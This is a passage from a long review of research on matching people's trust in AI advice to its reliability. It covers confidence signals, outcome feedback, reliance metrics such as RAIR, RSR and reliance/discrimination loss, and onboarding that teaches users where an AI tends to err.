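# Ways to match people's trust in AI to its reliability, beyond live signals and after-the-fact feedback, and how to choose among them

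## What trust calibration means and the two usual ways of doing it

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to how reliable that system is. It matters wherever a machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a diagnosis proposed by an AI or a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. People can trust such systems too much or too little. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, a survey of the field by Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), describes operators of a Patriot missile system who trusted the course of action it proposed and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See (2004), gives an older example of too little trust, in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undercut the benefits of the new equipment. Too little trust is easy to overlook because it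 causes no visible accident, but the harm can accumulate. Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate that judges would have detained 41.9% fewer people before trial, with no rise in crime, if they had agreed with an algorithm's forecasts of which defendants would fail to appear in court.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of trust calibration comes from research on automation, which began with autopilots and plant controllers. Bonnie Muir wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust", matching it to the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See reviewed the research that followed. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after drifting off course for a day or more because its crew failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to favour what an automated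 system suggests and disregard evidence against it. People also show the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, when they avoid a system that does better than a human, often after seeing it make a mistake.

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See define it more strictly as an attitude that rests on beliefs, but many experimenters measure the belief directly by asking how likely the AI is to get the next question right. Reliance is how the person acts on the AI's advice, and researchers can observe it only when the advice differs from the answer the person would have given anyway. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

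Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, though some formal measures define both by how often a person follows the AI overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, takes from earlier work a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is a fine ideal but too strict a standard for judging a single decision, since someone who follows an adviser with an excellent record and gets one wrong answer has not chosen badly. A more usable definition is that people should follow the AI where it is more likely to be right than they are, and not elsewhere. Appropriate reliance then depends partly on the user's own ability. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues set logic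 puzzles that people in a pilot study solved about 26% of the time. Most of those people would have gained by following the AI supplied in the study, even though it was wrong half the time.

Trust can be right on average and still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See add two properties to account for this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it tracks a particular function or moment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. A user who put its accuracy at 60% for every task would have been right on average, but 30 percentage points too high on grammar and 30 too low on pictures.

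### Answer, advice, answer again

Many experiments on reliance use a judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), people estimated how likely a couple who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Someone who starts at 30%, sees 70% from the AI and finishes at 50% has moved halfway towards the advice.

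Without the participant's first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone whose final answer matches the AI's followed its advice or had reached the same conclusion unaided. The first answer also lets them examine the most informative cases, in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong, or vice versa. Some studies skip this step and ask people either to accept the AI's answer or to give their own. That is arguably closer to how people use a chatbot, but it doesn't let researchers separate reliance on the AI from coincidental agreement.

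Even when a study measures decisions well, they can improve without people getting better at judging when to trust the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice, from an overall recommendation alone to one broken down by type of input, with explanations. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But the AI was right on 75% of trials, and people who saw the fuller displays followed it more often. They were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so with a less accurate AI the same change in behaviour could have made their decisions worse.

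*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications that tried to calibrate people's trust and found online and laboratory experiments but no field experiments.

### Signals shown with the answer

A real-time signal is information about reliability that the user gets along with the answer, such as a confidence score or a highlight on a doubtful word. Unlike a general accuracy figure, it is about that specific answer. Cancro and colleagues point out that a user who knows a system scored 99% in testing still can't tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong.

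Fregosi and colleagues tested how much the benefit of a confidence signal depends on the signal being right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, and participants answered each one before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was a script that labelled its confidence in each suggestion high, medium or low. In eight puzzles the label was appropriate, with high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven it was reversed, and in five it was medium. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was appropriate and by 2 points where it was not, and the 2-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

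When a wrong suggestion came with high confidence, more people gave up a correct answer. Showing low confidence on a correct suggestion had a stronger effect, leading more people to keep a wrong answer. The study's index of conservatism bias is the ratio of people who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice to people who took the advice. It was 0.54 when the correct advice came with high confidence and 6.29 when it came with low confidence.

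The 20-point gain is probably close to the best that a signal can do. When a confidence score is well calibrated, answers marked 80% are right four times in five, so one in five of those confident answers is still wrong. In this experiment, a fitting label never accompanied a confident mistake, so it nearly always showed whether the answer was right. The fitting and misfitting labels also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap may reflect the puzzles themselves.

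Signals from a real language model have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, choosing the set so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading words raised agreement with the AI to 73.0%, from 67.4% without a signal. Scores on the reasoning steps led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, so the display partly replaced checking. None of the three signals improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a signal and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and these differences were well within chance.

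The researchers suspect that the difficulty of the questions played a part and that the model's estimates were overconfident. Overconfidence is a fundamental problem because the system that makes an error must also warn about it. As Cancro and colleagues observe, the system must flag an output as wrong when it has no indication that it is. Warnings would be most useful in cases unlike anything in the training data, but a model's confidence is least informative in those cases.

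### Feedback after the decision

Post hoc feedback avoids this difficulty because it comes once the correct answer is known. After making a decision, the person learns whether the AI was right, whether they were right themselves, or both. Repeated feedback is meant to teach people how much to trust the system in later decisions.

In the speed-dating study, which had 1,511 participants across two experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that showing the real outcome after each prediction moved people towards the AI's advice more strongly and more consistently than explaining how the AI worked. Accuracy rose much less, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments. Part of the reason is that feedback made people erratic. The share of revisions that went past the AI's figure rose from 8.48% to 21.34%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.17% to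 6.57%. People who had followed the AI and found that their first guess would have been better tended to trust it less on the next couple, and often went against it. But a single failure was little reason to trust the AI less. It was right about 79% of the time, so even a user with perfectly calibrated trust would have seen it fail on roughly one couple in five.

Other people barely react at all. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants went through ten trials in each task. On every trial they chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then stated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The calculation treats a person's starting belief *p* as if it rested on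 *S* earlier observations. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

To estimate *S*, they asked participants before each task what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. For someone who starts at 70% with an *S* of 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or about 64%. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule prescribes.

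The first analysis described this as slow learning. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a reanalysis of all 7,200 trials by the same three researchers, shows that 67.3% of the belief reports did not move at all after feedback, and about another 9% moved by less than five points. The researchers measured updating as a slope, where 1 means moving exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.494 over all reports and 0.949 among those that moved. The overall slope therefore describes almost nobody, because it averages a majority of reports that did not move with a minority that moved about as far as they should.

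Leaving out the zeros necessarily raises the slope, which accounts for some of that jump, and the researchers do not present the higher figure as proof that people are good learners underneath. An unchanged report is also weak evidence that a participant learned nothing, since they may have rounded, grown tired of the slider, or shifted by too little to bother reporting. Still, accurate starting estimates do not explain why some people never changed their reports. They began about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and finished just as far off, while the others started at a similar distance and narrowed the gap to 21 points. Measures of AI literacy and of general trust in automation did not predict whose reports would stay unchanged. The best predictor of change on a given trial was surprise, meaning the distance between the outcome and what the person had expected.

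Biswas and colleagues therefore distinguish between feedback that fails because beliefs change too little or not at all, and feedback that changes beliefs but not behaviour. People whose beliefs have not changed may need the evidence in another form, such as a running tally instead of one outcome at a time. If someone's belief has changed but they still accept everything the AI suggests, they need help using that belief to make decisions, and more evidence will not provide it. The data mainly concern failures of belief. In the original analysis, people who thought the AI was more accurate did hand over more decisions to it, so a gap between belief and behaviour remains a possibility to test for elsewhere.

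### What both remedies depend on

For a real-time signal to work, answers given with high confidence must in fact be correct more often than those given with low confidence. Feedback works only if people find out the true outcomes soon enough and often enough to learn from them. Ten trials are few even for a flawless learner. A person who first estimates an AI's accuracy at 70%, with an *S* of 10, and then sees it get three out of ten answers right should, by Bayes' rule, still estimate its accuracy at 50%.

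Outside the laboratory, people often don't learn such outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy over a few rounds when they learned the true answers, but notes that such feedback may be rare in practice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice come late, and many historical, interpersonal and political questions are never settled. The outcomes should also come from the task at hand, because people carry their impressions from one task to the next. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a belief ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about three points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy in the first task did not predict its accuracy in the second.

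Where these conditions fail, or hold and are not enough, there are other places to intervene:

- before use, by teaching people where the AI fails and where they fail themselves;
- in the order of steps, for instance by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's;
- in what the AI contributes, which may be evidence or a question in place of an answer, or in some cases nothing;
- in the fit between signal and user, including confidence scores that designers transform to allow for the way people read them;
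- in the AI's manner, meaning its wording and persona;
- in the organisation around the user, through pay, accountability and checks on finished decisions.

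## Measuring whether people rely too much or on the wrong cases

Before choosing where to intervene, a designer has to know what users are getting wrong. Users may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. A general warning can help people who follow the AI too often, but it doesn't help those who follow it in the wrong cases. The simplest measures of reliance don't distinguish between these two problems.

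### What people do with the advice

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person changes their first answer to the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists it alongside a looser measure, the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. A switch rate of 80% is good when the AI is right in nearly every disagreement, but far too high when it is wrong in most of them.

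*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines the over-reliance rate as the share of the AI's wrong answers that match the person's final answer, and the under-reliance rate as the share of its right answers that don't. Neither rate accounts for the person's first answer, so both treat coincidental agreement with the AI as reliance.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get rid of these coincidences by counting only cases in which the person and the AI start out disagreeing. They use two measures:

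- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse, so neither figure means much without the other.

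Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and judged again. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

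Without highlights, people gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and accepted right advice 29.6% of the time. These similar rates suggest that they mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In yes-or-no tasks like this one, a person who follows advice at the same rate whatever its quality will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 1, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is a rough gauge of how well people choose when to follow advice. The sum was 1.01 without highlights and 1.08 with them.

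The same two measures show when a person and an AI together will do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Let *CA* be the number of cases in which only the AI was right at first, and *IA* the number in which only the person was. If people stand by their answers wherever the two agree, the pair beats the AI when

RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*.

The left side counts the AI's mistakes that the person catches, and the right side counts the good advice that the person rejects. Schemmer and colleagues give this condition for complementary performance, but the pair must also beat the person alone, which requires the mirror-image condition: RAIR × *CA* > (1 − RSR) × *IA*. In the hotel experiment, people without highlights scored 53.9% after advice, better than the AI's 50% but worse than the 55.5% they had scored alone. People with highlights improved on their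 own first answers by about two and a half points, too little to establish complementary performance.

All of this requires asking people for a first answer, which changes the task. They have already worked through the question when they see the advice, and they may also be attached to their answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. As one alternative, they suggest predicting each user's first answer with a model built from people who solved the same cases without an AI, though the prediction would only approximate what that user would have said.

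### Why trust questionnaires are no substitute

A questionnaire is much easier to run than a two-answer experiment, and good ones do measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the competent use of generative AI, describes a validated 12-item scale and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted how much people intended to rely on the system.

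People's trust ratings are only loosely related to how much they rely on an AI. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who had just learned that an assistant was wrong four times out of four rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on a questionnaire, but still followed it on 61% of the final questions, which were the ones they had felt least sure about.

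People can also adjust their reliance well without their trust ratings showing it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust did not differ between the groups at any point, but people depended on the aid more when it was more reliable.

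People's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it, probably because the two have partly different causes. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI for its hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily because it was always available and they could ask it things anonymously. They consulted human experts less, even though they trusted them more. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that lowering someone's trust may do little to reduce their reliance if they use AI for convenience.

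Even a better questionnaire couldn't show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases if it produced only an overall trust score. In the hotel experiment, people who trusted the AI more took more of its advice, both good and bad, which gave them a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, although both relationships were weak. The highlights raised RAIR, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

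Even measures of behaviour can suggest opposite conclusions. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet most of their errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves the contradiction by measuring separately how much of their score people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

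Their method compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each is to be right in cases like that one, and picks one of the two. The framework then needs five quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker takes the AI's answer.
- The **rational baseline** is the score from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
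- The **rational benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- The **value of complementation** is the benchmark minus the baseline, and so the most that combining the two can add.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best score possible at the person's own reliance level. To find it, researchers rank the cases by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the person, and have the ideal decision-maker follow the AI from the top of the list until the person's rate is used up.

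The two losses are then

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / value of complementation

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / value of complementation.

In this framework, over-reliance means relying on the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means relying on it less often. Both terms describe an overall rate, unlike in most other studies.

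Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right in each. The AI is right in 90 of the 100 familiar cases but only 30 of the 100 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 120 right answers and always following the person gives 80, so the baseline is 120. The best policy is to follow the AI in familiar cases and the person in unusual ones, which gives 90 + 70 = 160 right answers. The value of complementation is therefore 160 - 120 = 40.

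Someone who follows the AI in 80% of both kinds of cases gets 72 familiar cases right by following it and 2 by rejecting its advice. In the unusual cases, the figures are 24 and 14, for a total of 112 right. This person follows the AI in 160 of the 200 cases. The best way to do that is to follow it in all the familiar cases and 60 of the unusual ones, which would get 90 + 18 + 28 = 136 right. The reliance loss is (160 − 136) / 40 = 0.6, and the discrimination loss is (136 − 112) / 40 = 0.6. The two losses add up to 1.2, and a sum above 1 always means that the person scored below the baseline and would have done better with a blanket policy.

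This person accepted wrong advice 64 times and rejected right advice 24 times. A general warning, which those counts would seem to justify, might cut the rate at which they follow the AI to 50% in both kinds of case. That matches the ideal decision-maker's overall rate, so the reliance loss disappears. But the score falls to 100, because the person loses more by rejecting good advice in the familiar cases than they gain by avoiding bad advice in the unusual ones. If they instead learned to tell the two kinds apart, and followed the AI in 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unusual ones, the score would rise to 140.

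| Behaviour | AI followed, familiar / unusual | Right out of 200 | Best at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% / 80% | 112 | 136 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a general warning | 50% / 50% | 100 | 160 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After learning the two kinds | 90% / 30% | 140 | 152 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Always following the AI | 100% / 100% | 120 | 120 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
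| Best policy | 100% / 0% | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The warning would look like a success in a study that reported only how often people accept wrong advice, since that rate drops from 80% to 50%. Reporting only RAIR would make the teaching look slightly harmful. Even the best policy has a RAIR of 0.75, because following the person in all the unusual cases means rejecting the AI's advice in the 30 where it happened to be right.

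The gain from teaching depends on whether the AI's mistakes have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random errors, which nobody can learn to spot. If the AI in the example had been right in 60 of the familiar cases and 60 of the unusual ones, always following it would still give 120 correct decisions, but knowing which cases were familiar and which were unusual would not help people improve on that. The value of complementation would be zero, and the only useful advice would be to follow the AI every time.

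Guo and colleagues found a similar case when they reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. No display could have produced much complementary performance, so the experiment was poorly suited to looking for it.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not improve their results further, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This lowered their score very little, because the best score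 possible at their actual rate of reliance was close to the benchmark. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Following the AI too often does little harm when its answer and the person's are about equally likely to be right in the extra cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations for this task should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

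The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised the share of appropriate decisions without making people better at telling right advice from wrong. The share rose by 2.1 points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each type of input, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

The method's weak point is its benchmark, which researchers have to estimate. This is hard when every case is different, as with written reviews. If they assume that the ideal decision-maker could have known the outcome of each case, the benchmark is a hindsight score. In the 200-case example it would be 200, since one side is always right, and the discrimination loss would then include bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound,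 they group similar cases and assume the ideal decision-maker knows only how often each side is right within a group. Their main results use the upper bound, so the exact size of the discrimination loss is somewhat uncertain, but they reached the same conclusions with the lower bound.

### What 22 studies measured

Few experiments report anything this detailed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the April 2026 review, covers 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. It groups them under three views of what appropriate reliance is.

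Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the AI's answer with the person's final answer and ignores their first one. Another ten take the appropriateness view and use RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the dominance view, which uses every combination of first answer, AI advice and final answer to assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

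The choice of view changes what counts as a failure. If a doctor misses a tumour, consults an AI that also misses it, and keeps the original reading, this is over-reliance under the traditional view, is not counted under the appropriateness view, and is detrimental reliance under the dominance view. If the AI finds the tumour and the doctor changes the reading, this is "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, even though the doctor did what one would hope. Two studies can therefore both report a fall in over-reliance but have measured different things.

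The review also counts seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. The things that helped included cognitive forcing functions (interface steps that make users think before they can go on), explanations laid out as logical deductions, and second opinions. Difficult tasks, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment and domain knowledge had negative effects. Explanations based on examples or influential features had no explicit effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty.

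The tally is only a rough guide. Designers usually cannot change how difficult a task is, so the inclusion of task difficulty in the list is little help in judging which remedies fail. The tally also does not reflect how large the effects were, and it combines results based on different measures. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues note that the 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which the review lists as a success for cognitive forcing, did not consider under-reliance. When a study shows only that over-reliance fell, people may have become better at choosing when to follow the AI, or they may have followed it less whether or not it was right, like the person who received the general warning. The studies also differ from ordinary use because 20 of the 22 recruited novices and seven simulated the AI.

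### Decisions with no settled right answer

Every measure so far depends on the assumption that somebody knows the right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers also make this assumption about decisions where it doesn't hold. They first object that researchers describe trust calibration and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, by changing how trustworthy an AI is and counting how often people go along with it. This is a fair criticism of much of the research, and the remedy is to measure the two separately rather than infer one from the other.

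Their main objection is harder to answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with fog on both paths and a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. But we can learn almost nothing from that about whether the hiker decided well. It may have been more sensible to turn back or wait for the fog to lift, which the AI didn't mention.

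Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems to explain what has gone wrong. In a small world, the options and their possible consequences are known, and any missing probabilities could in principle be found. In a large world, some of the options, consequences or goals are unknown and may be unknowable. They argue that trust calibration fits only small worlds, because it needs a correct answer to check the AI against, a fixed standard, and an agreed list of options. An AI that changes what its user wants also changes the standard for judging its advice. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues, which assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark, works only when the decision problem is already settled.

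The framework can address some of this. Its benchmark is an expected score, so a reasonable choice does not count as a mistake just because an injury follows. The score can also measure more than accuracy. If researchers scored routes by risk of injury as well as time, following the AI to the shorter but exposed path could count as a loss, even though the AI was right about the distance. Researchers could also add waiting and turning back as options, but they would have to extend the framework because it only lets the decision-maker choose between the person's answer and the AI's.

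The framework cannot provide the payoff. If the hiker has not decided how to weigh a saved hour against the chance of a fall, or if talking to the AI changes how they weigh the two, there is no benchmark to calculate. The calculation also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Radiology and fake-review screening can provide them, but someone choosing a career makes that choice only a few times and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

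For such decisions, Benk and Sokol would judge whether the person framed the problem in a way that reflects their goals and chose a suitable strategy from options that include handing the question to an AI. They do not offer a way to score this, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success. They also accept that trust calibration is useful for small-world problems, and large decisions usually include some of these problems. For example, nobody can calculate a discrimination loss for advice to move abroad for a job, but the visa rules and tax rates the AI cites are either right or wrong, and people can be too quick or too slow to believe them.

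## Teaching people where the AI fails and where they fail

When an AI's mistakes follow a pattern, people can learn the pattern before they start using the AI. Researchers call this onboarding. It is the most direct remedy for discrimination loss, because it changes which advice people follow, not just how much. It also suits tasks where the true outcome comes late or never, since someone only has to collect cases with known answers once, in advance.

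People need to know an AI's error regions, the describable groups of cases in which it is wrong unusually often, such as blurred photographs or very short reviews. A general notice that the AI can make mistakes is not enough. Most of the research on finding and teaching error regions dates from 2021 to 2023 and used AIs that were either simulated or are now long out of date, so it is a better guide to how to teach people than to what today's models get wrong.

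### Finding the regions

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the most complete method. It needs four facts about each case: the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer people give without the AI, and whether people tend to use the AI's answer when they can. Finding the cases where the AI does worst isn't enough, because people may do even worse on those cases and should then still follow the AI, or they may already ignore it there and not need to be taught to.

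Software first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar cases close together. It then searches for a central point and a radius that mark off a group of cases in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would beat people's present habits. Over the cases in the group,

gain = errors under present habits − errors under the rule.

The search favours groups with a large gain and penalises those that are too big, too small, or too mixed in the action their cases call for. It keeps the best group, then repeats on the assumption that people will follow that group's rule.

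In the earlier example, a person followed the AI in 80% of 200 disagreements and got 74 of the 100 familiar cases and 38 of the 100 unusual ones right. Ignoring the AI in all the unusual cases would get 70 of them right, a gain of 32. Following it in all the familiar cases would get 90 right, a gain of 16. The search would therefore choose the unusual cases first. But in one of their tests, the researchers required that 80% of the cases in a region call for the same action. That requirement would rule out the more valuable lesson, because the person's own answer is right in only 70% of the unusual cases.

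A region found this way is only a set of coordinates, so it must be put into words. A language model reads captions for some cases inside the region and some outside it, and writes a description. The software then looks for counterexamples, meaning cases outside the region that fit the description well and cases inside that fit it badly, and the model revises the description with those added. One region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that they were empty, because captions don't mention the absence of cars. The description said the road was clear only after the software found a busy city street as a counterexample.

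On photographs of roads, a simulated team that followed the rules from ten regions made errors in 17.8% of cases, compared with about 19% when the regions came from three other methods. The method did less well at recovering regions that the researchers had planted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for the road photographs and 0.17 for a set of exam questions. A rule can apparently prevent some errors even if its region matches the real pattern poorly, but learning that rule does not teach a person where the AI actually fails.

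### Turning regions into lessons

In the 2023 study, onboarding starts with a card that describes the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and purpose, and compares its accuracy with people's. For a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card gave accuracies of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy for particular kinds of image. The figures for images with more than five traffic lights (90%) and with one to four (62%) were of little use, because someone who could count the traffic lights wouldn't need the AI's help. The figure for images without cars (83%) was more useful, because people can usually see whether there are cars before they decide about the lights.

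Each region then gets a lesson. The learner answers a case from the region, with the AI's answer available, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They read the description of the region, the rule, and how accurate people and the AI are there. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong. During later work, the interface can remind them of the rule whenever a case falls in one of the regions.

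An earlier version left people to work out the description for themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) assumed that people compare a new case with the examples they remember, apply the lesson of any that are close enough, and otherwise fall back on old habits. If people learn like this and every region is perfectly consistent, repeatedly adding the most useful next example achieves at least 63% of the improvement from the best possible set. On one image task, four examples raised simulated learners' accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

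Real learners did not do as well. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and split them into three groups of 50. They found only a few small regions of error in the real model they had planned to use, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group worked through nine examples and wrote down a lesson from each, such as which topics the AI was good at. A second group studied examples chosen by another method, and a third had no teaching. On a measure of how closely answers matched the correct wording, the first group scored 58.2, the second 52.9 and the untaught group 57.6.

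The untaught group had an advantage because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The main obstacle, though, was that only 25 of the 50 people in the first group wrote accurate lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. Some of that gap may be because people who write accurate lessons are more attentive anyway, but it gave the researchers a reason to supply the descriptions in their later method. People with accurate lessons also often failed to apply them, and handed the AI questions on topics where it was always wrong.

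### Results with real models

The 2023 study tested the full method on two tasks with real models. In one, people looked for traffic lights with the help of an older object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022. About 50 people took part in each condition, and all of them saw the introductory card.

| Condition | Traffic lights, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
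|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons, with reminders | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Reminders without lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points and cut the average answer time from 7.8 seconds to 5.9. It is less clear that the region descriptions caused these gains. Another group practised with feedback on regions found by a rival method, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was not clearly worse than the full method either, since the 2.2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. Practice with feedback may therefore account for part of the benefit.

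The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, so there were fewer occasions to overrule it. Its one-sentence explanations also often included a statement that it lacked the information to answer, so people had less need of a lesson about when to doubt it.

Reminders did not help on either task. People who had taken the lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of traffic-light images without reminders and 66.5% with them, but they were less accurate with reminders. On exam questions, people with only reminders scored five points lower than people with neither reminders nor lessons and took six seconds longer, although the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

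The 2021 paper gives two reasons for teaching people the rule even if software can tell which cases belong to a region and could apply the rule itself. Law or accountability may require a human to make the final decision, and people may have information about a case that the AI lacks. For instance, a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to break the rule.

### Short descriptions beside the answer

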